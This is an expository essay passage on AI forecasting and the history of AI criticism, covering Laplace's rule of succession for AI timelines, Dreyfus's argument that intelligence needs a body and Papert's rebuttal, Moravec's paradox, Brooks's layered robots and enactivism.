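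The AI Futures Project has often revised its forecasts. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* describes how, during 2025, three of the project's researchers moved their dates later. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo brought forward his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. The METR report came out less than three months later, and even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. It is sensible to revise a forecast when new evidence appears, but revisions this large show that no one should rely much on the exact date.

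In this case the model's forecast had been too slow, and the panel made a similar error about a smaller question. METR measures the length of software task that an AI can complete 80% of the time, expressed as the time a person would need. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

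Forecast dates for human-level AI are no longer moving back as fast as time passes. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, noted that the median forecast seemed to have moved back by about a year every year. He described a survey, published in 2014, of the hundred most-cited living AI scientists, whose median date was 2050. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts also gave 2050, but for a more demanding standard. In Grace's surveys, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. This shift could still turn out to be another burst of excess optimism.

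In 2015, Muehlhauser also confidently predicted that no AI would be able to do most human jobs within ten years. He was right, as no such AI existed by October 2025.

### What sixty years without success are worth

People who point to AI's failed promises rarely say how far the failures should lower anyone's expectations. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule that gives a number. He asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen on every day so far. His rule of succession amounts to adding two imaginary observations to the real ones, one success and one failure, and then taking the fraction of successes. After *n* failed attempts and no successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

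1 / (*n* + 2)

If AI research began in 1956 and each year counts as one attempt, there had been 60 failures by 2016. The chance of human-level AI in the next year was then 1/62, or about 1.6%. To get the chance over ten years, multiply together the chances of failing in each:

61/62 × 62/63 × … × 70/71 = 61/71

Everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator, so the chance of ten more failures is 86% and the chance of success is 14%. According to *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, something that hasn't happened in *n* years has an even chance of not happening for another *n* + 1 years, which in this case means until 2077.

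These figures assume that the chance of success is unknown but the same every year, and that before the first attempt every value of that chance, from zero to certainty, is equally likely. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson points out that the second assumption is absurd for AI. It implies that in 1956 there was a 50% chance of success within a year and a 91% chance within ten. The results also depend on how long each attempt is assumed to last. If each lasts two years instead of one, the 91% falls to 83%, and if each lasts a month, it rises to 99%.

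Davidson's remedy is to start with a more realistic chance of success in the first year. He settled on about 1 in 300, based partly on how long other ambitious technologies had taken, though he thought anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 was reasonable. The chance after *n* failed years is then 1/(300 + *n*), so 60 failed years lower it from 1/300 to 1/360, a fall of only one sixth.

This is a serious problem for the track-record argument. By 2016, someone who had expected success almost at once, as Laplace's starting point implies, should have become far more pessimistic, while someone who had always thought the problem might take centuries should hardly have changed their mind, because they expected sixty years of failure. A very low estimate for the near future therefore has to come mostly from an initial belief that the problem was extremely hard.

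Davidson also tried counting researchers' work or computing power instead of years. Both have grown quickly, so a recent decade counts as many more attempts than an early one. In 2021 he combined these methods and put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

None of these calculations uses any information about how much AI has improved. They would give the same answer for 2016 whether the best programs could barely play noughts and crosses or could do nine tenths of human jobs. Evidence about progress should therefore change the figure. Suppose, for illustration, that the progress people observe is three times as likely if human-level AI is less than ten years away as if it is further off. Laplace's 14% is equivalent to odds of 10 to 61, and tripling them gives 30 to 61, or a 33% chance. If progress had stalled instead, and a stall were three times as likely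 when human-level AI is further off, the odds would fall to 10 to 183, or about 5%.

Much of the dispute about current forecasts is over how big that multiplier should be. People who think LLMs are improving along a path that leads to human-level AI will choose a large one, while those who consider this an example of the first-step fallacy will choose a number close to 1. Counting failed forecasts can't show which group is right.

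Some evidence suggests that forecasters do better when they use what they know about progress. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a website where people compete to predict events. The site's combined forecasts beat Laplace's rule on the 56 questions about AI, but by less than on questions in general. Most of these questions were about near-term events, such as whether a company would release a product, so this success only weakly supports forecasts of human-level AI.

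### Doubt in both directions

Armstrong and Sotala concluded that people should be much less certain about any predicted date for AI. Critics often conclude instead that AI will come later than forecasters expect. Alexander warns against this inference and against the opposite one, that AI will come sooner. People who think AI is far off remember the forecasters who fell for hype, while people who think it is close remember the experts who failed to foresee ChatGPT. Each group then adjusts the date only in the direction it already favours.

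When a forecast relies on the same kind of evidence as the early ones did, such as one impressive demonstration, it is reasonable to expect a later date than the one given. That adjustment isn't justified for every forecast, because experts since 2016 have often predicted advances later than they happened, above all in mathematics. Anyone who distrusts the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 because of this record should also distrust anyone who is sure that human-level AI is fifty years away.

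Missed dates are even weaker evidence about whether human-level AI is possible. The work Dostert and Simon described was possible, but they got their dates wrong because they did not know how much of it remained. To show that software can never have human-level intelligence, a critic would have to identify something software lacks and explain why more work could not supply it.

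## Why did Hubert Dreyfus think that intelligence needs a body?

Hubert Dreyfus came to believe that computers need bodies to be intelligent. He taught philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1960s and specialised in phenomenology, the study of how people experience the world. His 1965 paper for RAND compared Simon's predictions with the programs of the day and tried to explain why progress had slowed. He said little about the body in that paper, though a footnote mentioned the view that it plays "a crucial role" in intelligent behaviour, which he declined to defend there. He took up that view in a 1967 article, *Why Computers Must Have Bodies in Order to Be Intelligent*, and developed it at length in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972).

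Dreyfus therefore had two arguments, one that intelligence can't be written down as rules and one that it needs a body. The first could be sound even if the second is not.

### Three abilities that programs lacked

In the RAND paper, Dreyfus looked at what chess players say when they think aloud. One player began, "Again I notice that one of his pieces is not defended, the Rook", and then worked through the moves that might win it. Dreyfus called this second step "counting out". Chess programs also tried possible moves one after another, but the player had to find the rook before he could count anything out. Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that people consider far fewer than 100 positions before they move, which leaves little room for checking every piece and its possible defenders.

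Dreyfus thought the player was dimly aware of the whole board, and that this awareness made one part of it look interesting. He called this fringe consciousness, the same kind of awareness people have of a ticking clock that they notice only when it stops. Simon thought players might be counting out unconsciously, at great speed. Dreyfus asked why, in that case, they would switch to slow, conscious thought instead of counting out unconsciously until they found the best move. His objection is a good reason to think that noticing and counting out are different processes, but it doesn't show that a computer can't do both.

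Dreyfus took his example of telling the essential from the accidental from logic. Newell, Shaw and Simon had designed a program that planned its proofs. It had twelve operations for changing one formula into another. Eight were "essential" because they made large changes, such as shortening "P or P" to "P". The other four made small changes, such as turning "P or Q" into "Q or P". The program first solved a simplified problem that ignored the small changes, then used the solution as a plan for the full proof. Dreyfus pointed out that the programmers had done the part that required insight themselves, by sorting the operations before the program ran, so the program only had to search.

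The third ability was ambiguity tolerance, which Dreyfus illustrated with an example from Bar-Hillel. A boy is looking for his toy box and finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Readers know at once that the pen is a playpen, because they know roughly how big toy boxes and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to work this out. He thought it "utterly chimerical" to supply a computer with a universal encyclopedia, because people know too many facts.

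Dreyfus added that people don't remove every ambiguity. "Stand near me" might mean "press up against me" when a parent says it to a child in a crowd, and "stand a mile away" when one scientist says it to another at Los Alamos. The listener makes the meaning only as exact as the task requires. He thought a computer needed an exact meaning before it could do anything.

### Why more rules would not help

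Programmers could reply that they only needed to write more rules. Dreyfus saw three obstacles to this, one of which he called the infinity of facts. He gave the example of betting on a horse race. People usually consider the horse's age, its past performance and its jockey, but the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just had a fight with the owner. A program can never finish checking every fact that could matter, and if it ignores some of them, it will sometimes miss what an intelligent person would have noticed.

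Philosophers now call this difficulty the frame problem. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes introduced the term in 1969 for a narrower puzzle in logic. A programmer who writes rules for what an event changes also needs a way to specify everything the event leaves unchanged, without writing a separate rule for each item.

The philosopher Charles Taylor extended the racing example in a way that shows both versions, and Dreyfus used it in his book. Suppose the jockey's mother died yesterday. Her death may well change how hard the jockey rides, but it doesn't change the horse's weight, the length of the track or the rules of betting, and nobody would bother to check those. A programmer might store the fact that people often do badly just after a relative dies, but would hardly label it "horse racing", because it affects almost everything people do. If the program instead retrieves every fact connected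 with jockeys, men and horses, Taylor warned, the results will include centaurs. A regular gambler who reads the obituary sees immediately that the bet has become riskier.

Another obstacle is a regress of rules. A program could use rules to decide which facts matter, but it would then need more rules to decide which of those rules apply. Dreyfus gave the example of a knife, which means one thing at dinner, another in an operating theatre and another in a fight. The program has to identify the setting before it can interpret the knife. But it can identify the setting only by interpreting the things in it, and to interpret those it needs a broader setting still.

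The last obstacle is circularity. A chess program has to work out whether a piece is in danger. That depends on what defends the piece, who is attacking and whether either side can force checkmate, which itself depends on which pieces are in danger. Dreyfus thought a program would have to either break the circle at an arbitrary point and play crudely, or loop forever.

Circularity is the weakest of the three objections. Engineers routinely solve sets of equations in which every quantity depends on the others. They start with rough guesses and have a computer improve them repeatedly until they stop changing. The frame problem was much harder for symbolic AI. Cyc has millions of rules, but it still has to find the few that matter at a given moment.

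### Where the body comes in

All these difficulties arise only if facts start out meaningless and something has to sort them. In the central chapters of *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus argued that people never have to do this sorting, because their skills, their needs and a familiar world have already settled what is relevant. He drew mainly on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who described how people understand things by using them, and the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who wrote about the body's part in perception.

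Dreyfus began with skills such as driving and dancing. Learners follow rules slowly and awkwardly at first, and at some point no longer need them. Dreyfus denied that they go on following the same rules unconsciously. He imagined someone who waves a hand at random, touches something, and finds that this satisfies a need. To touch it again, the person needs no geometry and no principle except "Do that again". A scientist could describe the movement with equations, but they play no part in producing it.

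Dreyfus counted perception as a bodily skill too. If you reach for a glass of water and get milk by mistake, the first sip tastes of neither. The taste makes no sense until you guess that it is milk. Then you can tell whether it is fresh or sour. You think of milk and not petrol because you are sitting at a meal. The expectation comes first and gives the details their meaning. Dreyfus thought a computer would have to start with the details and build up the whole.

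Needs also determine what people notice. A man who has fallen among thugs immediately sees a bulge in someone's pocket as a threat, without having to calculate its significance. A programmer could give a computer a list of goals and a number for the importance of each, but Dreyfus thought human needs could not all be listed in advance. People often feel a vague dissatisfaction and discover what they needed only when something relieves it. A man who falls in love comes to need one particular woman, though he had no such need before he met her.

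Finally, people live among things that others have arranged for human purposes. A driver sees another car's indicator as a sign to give way. Dreyfus argued that people therefore don't need a complete mental model of the world, because they can use the world itself. He found some support in a report by Edward Feigenbaum on the Stanford Research Institute group that built the robot Shakey. When the group simulated a robot on a computer, 90% of the work went into simulating its surroundings. The researchers concluded that it was cheaper to build a real robot and let it get its information from the real world. Dreyfus found this idea interesting, but thought such a robot would still treat the world as a set of facts and would have no needs by which to organise them.

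His whole argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To behave intelligently in everyday life, one has to pick out what is relevant.
2. Explicit rules cannot do this, because of the obstacles above.
3. People can do it because their skills and needs shape what they perceive.
4. Skills and needs of this kind depend on having a body.
5. So a computer that follows rules and has no such body cannot behave intelligently in everyday life.

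Even if the first four steps are true, they don't rule out a system that has no body and doesn't rely on explicit rules. They would rule it out only if bodily skills and needs were the sole alternative to rules. Dreyfus wrote that there was "no reason to suppose" that anything could gain access to the human world by other means. That is a fair challenge to people who claim to have found another means, but it doesn't prove that none exists. Step 4 is also open to dispute. The sociologist Harry Collins thinks that a machine needs a place in social life, and that for this it need not have "more than a minimal body" (Collins 2008, *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus*).

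### Four assumptions behind the optimism

Dreyfus wondered why researchers remained so confident while their programs disappointed them. Dreyfus blamed four assumptions:

- **Biological:** the brain processes information with something like on/off switches.
- **Psychological:** the mind works on separate bits of information according to formal rules.
- **Epistemological:** people can express everything they know in formal, logical terms.
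- **Ontological:** the world consists of facts that are all independent of one another.

He thought the last three were much older than computers. In an essay, he and his brother Stuart trace them to the seventeenth-century philosophers Thomas Hobbes, who called reason "nothing but reckoning", and Gottfried Leibniz, who hoped to assign every object a number and settle disputes by calculation.

Dreyfus challenged the biological assumption by citing John von Neumann, one of the inventors of the modern computer. Von Neumann had written in 1956 that nerves seemed to carry information partly in how frequently they fired, which varies continuously. Dreyfus challenged the psychological assumption by pointing out that planets don't solve differential equations to stay in their orbits, although astronomers use such equations to describe those orbits. Similarly, a psychologist might describe a skill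 with rules that play no part in how anyone performs it.

The comparison with planets is good, but it also helps the case for AI. If describing a process and carrying it out are different things, a computer might get the same results as a brain by a different process. Dreyfus recognised that researchers who wanted only to build useful machines could drop the biological and psychological assumptions. But he thought they still had to assume that people's knowledge could be written down and that it could be divided into separate pieces. Symbolic AI relied on both assumptions, including in expert systems, whose builders had trouble with the tacit knowledge of specialists, much as Dreyfus would have expected.

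### Papert's reply and a game of chess

Seymour Papert, who worked with Minsky at MIT, was furious. In an internal memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*, Papert (1968) accused Dreyfus of getting almost all his facts wrong and of declaring programs impossible that "a beginner could write". Much of the memo is abuse, but some of its objections are serious.

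Papert thought Dreyfus was holding computers to a superhuman standard, since a person who hasn't heard about the jockey's quarrel may lose a bet just as a program that ignores it may. In his book, Dreyfus agreed that gamblers aren't omniscient, but said they can recognise that such a fact matters when they come across it. He thought programs lacked this ability.

Papert also complained that Dreyfus knew only the most obvious ways to write a program. Dreyfus worried about how long a computer would take to search a huge list, as though it had to read every item in turn, but programmers already knew how to organise a computer's memory so that it could go almost directly to the right entry. This is a fair criticism of the 1965 paper. Taylor's example of the jockey's mother is harder to answer, because an index helps only if someone has foreseen what the fact will be relevant to.

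Papert's deeper objection is that introspection doesn't show how a machine must think, or even how the brain does. For example, a clear blue sky looks smooth, although the eye detects it with a mosaic of separate cells. Similarly, Dreyfus may have accurately described what the chess player experiences, but that doesn't show what the player's brain is doing.

Finally, Papert accused Dreyfus of ignoring quantity, writing that his theory of computing "takes account of no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'". Dreyfus had said that computers could master checkers (draughts) but would have trouble with chess. Papert accepted as plausible an estimate of about 7 legal moves in a typical checkers position and 30 in a chess position. A program that looks four moves ahead would then face about 2,400 sequences in checkers and 810,000 in chess. A fast enough computer can overcome this big difference,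 and Papert asked what a machine with a million times the capacity could do.

In 1967, Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. Dreyfus lost badly. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game alongside a quotation from the RAND paper, "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965 and had made no prediction.

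He was right about the sentence. But he had also cited the weakness of chess programs as evidence that AI was close to its limit, and within two years a program, Mac Hack, was good enough to beat him. Papert thought that if Mac Hack was significant progress, Dreyfus had a poor method for finding the limit. If it was not significant because it could not beat a champion, then in Papert's view Dreyfus was saying only that computers would not be superhuman, which was no reason to mock people who were trying to match ordinary competence.

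Although Papert made the stronger argument about what was possible in principle, Dreyfus judged the research of his own day more accurately. Half a century later, Muehlhauser thought Dreyfus had been largely right about the methods of the 1960s. General-purpose search and hand-written rules did not lead to everyday intelligence, however much researchers improved them.

### How his four kinds of task turned out

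Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four areas and said what computers could do in each. He used the same areas in 1965 and 1972 but numbered them differently, so the table identifies them by name and follows the 1972 version.

| Area | Dreyfus's examples | His verdict in 1972 | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associationistic, where meaning and context don't matter | Memorising nonsense syllables, word-for-word translation | Programmable | Programs already did these things |
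| Simple formal, with exact rules and manageable calculation | Noughts and crosses, reading a typed page | Programmable | Routine for decades |
| Complex formal, with exact rules but too many possibilities to check | Chess, Go, proving theorems for which no mechanical method exists | Partly programmable, with serious trouble ahead | Computers beat the world chess champion in 1997 and a leading Go player in 2016, and had solved famous open problems in mathematics by 2026 |
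| Nonformal, which depends on meaning and situation | Riddles, translating ordinary language, recognising varied or distorted patterns, open-ended everyday problems | Impossible in principle for programs that work on separate, explicit facts | Software translates well, recognises faces and handwriting, and solves many riddles; its record on open-ended problems is mixed |

Dreyfus was right about the two easy areas, as almost anyone would have been, but he was far too pessimistic about what digital computers could do in the other two.

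Computers mastered chess mainly through the kind of counting out that Dreyfus thought would run into trouble. Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, while the players Dreyfus discussed considered fewer than 100 before each move. This supports Papert's point about quantity. The success in Go fits Dreyfus's account better. His table gives the appropriate procedure for chess and Go as "global intuition and detailed counting out", and AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol in 2016, worked much like this. Its neural networks picked out promising moves and judged positions as a whole, and a search then checked the consequences. Dreyfus described both parts of the procedure well, but he was wrong to think that a digital computer could do only one of them.

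In his table, Dreyfus wrote "None" for the kind of program that could handle nonformal tasks. Translation is the clearest counterexample. When a sentence says that a toy box is in a pen, current LLMs easily translate "pen" as a playpen, although nobody has given them a rule about the sizes of boxes and pens.

Speech recognition is a harder case for the argument about the body. Dreyfus considered it the most striking example of how people's expectation of the whole determines how they perceive the parts, since they hear the same sound as different letters depending on what they think the speaker means. He wrote that nobody knew how to begin building a machine that could take dictation, and that further progress was "unlikely". Software now takes dictation from almost anyone. He was right that context matters, and modern systems rely heavily on it. But these systems have no bodies or needs,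 so using context to recognise speech doesn't require a body or needs.

In his memo, Papert made fun of the 1967 article for suggesting that a mechanical arm controlled by a digital computer could hardly be fast enough to play table tennis. By 2024 a robot arm from Google DeepMind was playing at the level of a human amateur, with a digital computer doing the calculations before the ball arrived.

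### Machines "of an entirely different sort"

Dreyfus never claimed that only living things could be intelligent. In 1965 he wrote that significant progress on the hard tasks would have to wait for computers "of an entirely different sort", and that the only existing prototype was the human brain. In 1972 he saw no reason in principle why people could not build an artificial agent with a body, if they used components enough like those of a human being.

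A defender could say that the success of neural networks doesn't count against Dreyfus because they are a different sort of machine from the ones he criticized. Part of the book supports this. Dreyfus discussed the possibility that the brain is a large array of randomly connected neurons, like Rosenblatt's perceptron. He noted that a digital computer could simulate such a network, but that the result would not be the kind of program he was attacking, because no one would have written rules for it to reason with. He also quoted Shannon's hope for a new type of computer that would work naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities", which is a reasonable description of a neural network.

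Other passages don't fit this defence. Dreyfus wrote repeatedly that the limits applied to digital computers, and near the end of the book he placed his long-term hopes in "nondigital automata". Today's neural networks run on digital chips. He had accepted in 1965 that a digital computer could in principle simulate the physics of a brain, but he considered this useless in practice, since nobody knew the equations and solving them would take far too long. Simulating a network much simpler than a brain and training it on examples turned out to be a practical option between writing out the rules of thought and simulating a brain's chemistry.

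The exception therefore protects his argument against hand-written rules, which is still a good one, but not his broader claims about digital computers. The restriction rules out very little if "an entirely different sort" of computer can include an ordinary digital computer running a different program.

### Do systems that learn escape the argument?

Dreyfus was less sure of his case against machines that learn than of his case against machines that follow rules. In 1972 he considered a "child computer" that might start with simple responses and gradually become intelligent. He thought the psychology and computing of the time could not settle whether this would work, though he suspected that learning needed the same human abilities as adult thought. Bar-Hillel, whom Dreyfus quoted in the RAND paper, had also treated learning as a possible exception, doubting that machines would ever consistently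 produce good translations unless they could learn in a sophisticated way.

When interest in neural networks revived, Dreyfus partly welcomed them. His 1996 essay *The Current Relevance of Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Embodiment* argued that the theory of neural networks supported Merleau-Ponty's account of skill, but had "a long way to go" before it could produce what Merleau-Ponty called an intentional arc. *Intelligence without representation* (Dreyfus, 2002) explains this term as the close connection between an active body and its world. In his account, as people become skilled, situations start to look different to them and call for different actions, without their storing the skill as a description in the mind.

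Dreyfus was also dissatisfied with robots, and evidently did not think that giving a machine wheels and sensors was enough. From the late 1980s, some researchers tried to build machines on principles like Heidegger's. People often put Brooks's robots in this group because they reacted to the world directly and had no detailed internal model of it. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) concluded that the attempt had failed and that the remedy was to make such AI more Heideggerian.

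LLMs avoid the obstacles he raised in 1965, roughly as follows. As the network learns to predict text, it comes to give weight to the parts of a passage that help, so nobody has to list the facts that might matter. It doesn't need rules for choosing rules, because it applies the same kind of calculation to every passage, and what it has learned is spread across its connections. It also doesn't have to fix the meaning of one word before the next, because it represents each word in a way that depends on the surrounding words and revises these representations over many layers. The words "box" and "pen" can therefore help to settle each other's meanings.

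In a letter to the *New York Review of Books*, Dreyfus accepted that a list of AI's failures could not prove intelligent machines impossible. But he challenged optimists to show that the human context "can either be ignored or programmed". LLMs learn a good deal of that context from examples, which is different from either ignoring it or having it programmed in.

A follower of Dreyfus could reply that the examples came from people with bodies. Hunger, fear, tiredness and love shaped the text an LLM learns from, so the model may have learned its sense of relevance from the people who wrote that text. This is plausible, and it would explain why an LLM can recognize that a mother's death might affect a race. But if a system can learn enough of this sense from people to act intelligently, it doesn't need a body of its own. That leaves only the weaker claim that some creatures with bodies had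 to exist first.

Dreyfus's argument may still have force where people have written little for software to learn from. He quoted Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that the most important aspects of things are hidden from us by their "simplicity and familiarity". People rarely write down what everyone with a body already knows, such as how a full cup feels when it is about to spill. If Dreyfus was right about the body, software that has learned from text should do worst on this kind of knowledge, and more text should help it less than practice would.

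## What did roboticists and embodied cognition researchers add?

Dreyfus argued from philosophy that intelligence needs a body. In the 1980s some roboticists came to a similar view because their machines could barely cross a room. They also proposed building AI differently, by starting with simple machines that move about and adding abilities until the machines could think.

### Moravec's paradox

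These roboticists had encountered Moravec's paradox, the mismatch between what is hard for people and what is hard for machines. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes how researchers at MIT and Stanford were shocked in the early 1970s when they connected cameras and arms to their computers. Programs that only reasoned did about as well as "college freshmen", but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. By 1991 Carnegie Mellon had computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but a robot that could find and move the pieces would still have been complex and unreliable.

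Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, animals survived by seeing and moving well, so natural selection organised large parts of the brain to do those tasks efficiently. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it, but they did not notice this until they could compare themselves with computers. They also overlooked how hard seeing and walking are, because nearly everyone can do both.

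He estimated that a computer needs about a billion calculations a second to match the human retina and about ten trillion to match the whole brain. He thought the average computer of 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic and a million times worse at perception and movement. A single video game graphics card can now do more than ten trillion calculations a second, so if his estimate was right, a lack of computing power no longer holds robots back.

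The evolutionary explanation accounts well for why people misjudge which tasks are hard, but it is less reliable for predicting which tasks will be easy for machines. Language is also recent in evolutionary terms, yet computers could hardly hold a conversation until LLMs arrived. According to the Wikipedia article *Moravec's paradox*, Allen Newell had already called the contrast between easy reasoning and hard perception a "myth" in 1983.

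Moravec also made the bolder claim that moving about produces intelligence. In *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (1980), he pointed out that intelligence had evolved separately in mammals, birds, and octopuses and squid, all of which are mobile. Most of the octopus's shellfish relatives are slow, nearly blind and unintelligent. He described a film in which an octopus pulls the cork from a fishbowl to reach the lobster inside. He concluded that roving robots were on "the direct path to human equivalence".

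The comparison is good evidence that an active life favours intelligence in animals. But every animal has to find its own food, so none has evolved under the conditions AI researchers can give a machine, which can stay still while people supply it with energy and written knowledge.

### Shakey's cycle

Shakey, the Stanford Research Institute's mobile robot, was the model for two decades of work. It operated in a cycle:

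1. **Sense:** a television camera on the robot sent pictures to a separate computer.
2. **Model:** the computer identified the objects in view and added them to a description of the world in symbolic logic.
3. **Plan:** a program called STRIPS worked out a sequence of actions that would achieve a goal someone had typed in.
4. **Act:** other programs turned each action into movements, using a bump sensor and a record of how far the wheels had turned.

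Brooks wrote in his 1991 article *New Approaches to Robotics* that the cycle worked because the researchers had prepared the rooms. The rooms were bare except for large blocks and wedges, whose faces were different colours so that the edges stood out. The walls were a single colour, with dark skirting boards against a lighter floor, so the robot could easily find the corners and correct its estimate of its position.

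In later robots of this kind, one cycle often took one to five minutes, or longer. By then a person might have walked into the robot's path. Gat (1998) adds in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that if one step had an unexpected result, the robot would carry out the remaining steps in a situation they weren't planned for. Researchers called this "running researcher syndrome" because someone had to chase the robot and press its emergency stop.

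### A robot built in layers

Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, built a robot's control system in layers. Shakey's design required every stage to exist before the robot could do anything. Brooks instead built one complete layer that connected sensing to action for a single simple behaviour, tested it thoroughly and never changed it. He then added another layer on top. A higher layer could read signals inside a lower one and replace some of them with its own, while the rest of the lower layer went on working. He called this a subsumption architecture.

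His first robot of this kind, Allen, was about 17 inches wide and 30 inches tall, with a ring of twelve sonar sensors that measured distance by sound.

| Layer | What it senses | What it does | What it overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Sonar distances to nearby objects | Stops the robot if something is straight ahead, and moves it away from anything too close | Nothing |
| Wander | The avoid layer's calculation of where the obstacles are | Picks a new direction every ten seconds or so and bends it around obstacles | The avoid layer's commands to move away |
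| Explore | Whether the robot is idle, where there is open space, and how far the wheels have carried it | Picks a distant spot and steers towards it | The wander layer's random directions |

The avoid layer treats each obstacle as if it were pushing the robot away, with a force that falls with the square of the distance, and adds up the pushes to get a single direction. The wander layer adds a pull toward its current heading, so the robot curves around a chair without identifying it as a chair.

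If someone steps in front of the robot while it is exploring, the explore layer keeps sending the direction of its goal, and the wander layer bends that direction around the person. If the person is straight ahead, the avoid layer stops the robot. Afterwards, the explore layer uses the wheel measurements to steer back towards the goal. It needs no information about the person, so the layers do not need a shared model of the room. Each layer takes only the information it needs from the sensors or from another layer, and the next sonar reading replaces anything out of date.

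The same design let the robot recover from some errors. A faulty sonar reading sometimes led the explore layer to choose a goal behind a wall. The robot would approach until the pull of the goal and the push of the wall roughly cancelled out, then stop. After a few seconds the explore layer detected that the robot was idle and looked for another goal, without any part of the program diagnosing the problem.

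Brooks's robot Allen wandered around a laboratory and a computer room for a few hours without hitting anything, although the people walking near it were "careful to move slowly". Two people could herd it through a doorway. Brooks had outlined eight levels of ability, ending with a robot that could reason about how objects behave and change its plans. He had built the first two and part of the third, the explore layer, which relied on sonar because the program for finding corridors with cameras wasn't ready.

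Brooks's robots did have some models of the world. Allen's lowest layer made a simple map of the obstacles around the robot, and a later robot, Toto, stored each landmark it remembered in its own small network. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* quotes Brooks's complaint that critics said he rejected all representation, when he allowed "partial models of the world". He rejected only a single, complete model on which everything else depended.

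### Situated and embodied

In the 1991 article, Brooks distinguished two properties that people often confuse. A *situated* machine deals with the "here" and "now" of its surroundings, which directly influence what it does, rather than with an abstract description of them. An *embodied* machine has a body and experiences the world directly, so its actions immediately affect what it senses. A machine can have both properties, only one, or neither. The table combines two of his examples from 1991 with two from *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026).

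| | Embodied | Not embodied |
|---|---|---|
| **Situated** | A warehouse robot that avoids moving people and rolls wherever someone lightly pushes its handle | An airline booking system that answers thousands of requests a second from a constantly changing database |
| **Not situated** | A factory robot that corrects for gravity as it spray-paints, but repeats fixed movements without perceiving the object's shape | A program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers |

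A physical body doesn't automatically make a machine embodied in this sense. Brooks describes a robot with a moving face that holds a conversation and responds to the other person's expressions. He counts it as situated but "not really embodied", because it doesn't physically interact with its surroundings.

Some benefits of the new approach came from being situated, and software can be situated too. Philip Agre and David Chapman of MIT wrote Pengi, a program that played a video game without a detailed plan. It tracked things by their relation to the player, such as "the nearest opponent", so it didn't need a permanent name for each one. In *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that robots were neither necessary nor sufficient for studying complete agents in real surroundings. He proposed using operating systems and databases instead,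 partly because experiments there were cheaper. LLM agents now do much of their work in such software environments, so they are situated by Brooks's definition, though not embodied.

### Walking without a motor

A good body can make some computation unnecessary. Around 1990 the engineer Tad McGeer built two-legged machines that walked down a gentle slope without a motor or computer. Each leg swings forward like a pendulum, and in the version with knees, the knee bends by itself so the foot clears the ground. The foot lands, the body rolls over it, and the other leg swings through.

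The walker also corrects small disturbances without sensing them. It gains energy as it moves downhill and loses some whenever a foot hits the ground. Let *E* be its energy of motion just after a landing, *G* the energy the slope adds during a step, and *r* the fraction left after each landing. In a simplified version of the physics,

next *E* = *r* × (*E* + *G*)

Suppose *r* is 0.7 and *G* is 3 units. The walker then settles at 7 units, because 0.7 × (7 + 3) = 7. If a push raises its energy to 9, it has 8.4 after the next step and 7.98 after the second. If its energy drops to 5, it rises to 5.6 after the next step and keeps rising. The faster the walker moves, the more energy it loses at each landing, so it returns to the same gait in both cases. In a conventional robot, a program would have to measure the error and correct it.

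The machine can't stop, turn or walk uphill. But in 2005 engineers at Cornell University and elsewhere reported walkers of this type that used small motors to cross level ground. One used about as much energy as a person does to move the same weight the same distance.

Brooks gives a more practical example in his 2026 essay. A suction cup on a robot arm bends to fit whatever it touches, so the program doesn't have to work out the object's exact shape. Suction grippers are now much better than jointed robot hands at picking things out of a jumbled pile.

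Engineers who copy only the brain may therefore set themselves a harder problem than evolution solved. This matters a great deal for walking and grasping, but little for tasks such as algebra, which involve no physical work that a body could take over.

### Enactivism

Some researchers thought the body did more than simplify the brain's work. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described living things as systems that constantly produce their own parts. A cell, for example, makes the materials for its membrane, and the membrane contains the chemical reactions that make those materials. In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch brought this work into the study of the mind. The artist and robot builder Simon Penny recounts this history in *Enactive* (2017).

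They called their view enactivism and rejected the idea that the world comes ready-made and the mind forms an inner picture of it. What a creature perceives depends on what its body can do and what it needs. Bees see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people can't. Sugar is food to a bacterium only because the bacterium must eat to survive. A creature's world and its way of perceiving that world develop together, through what it does.

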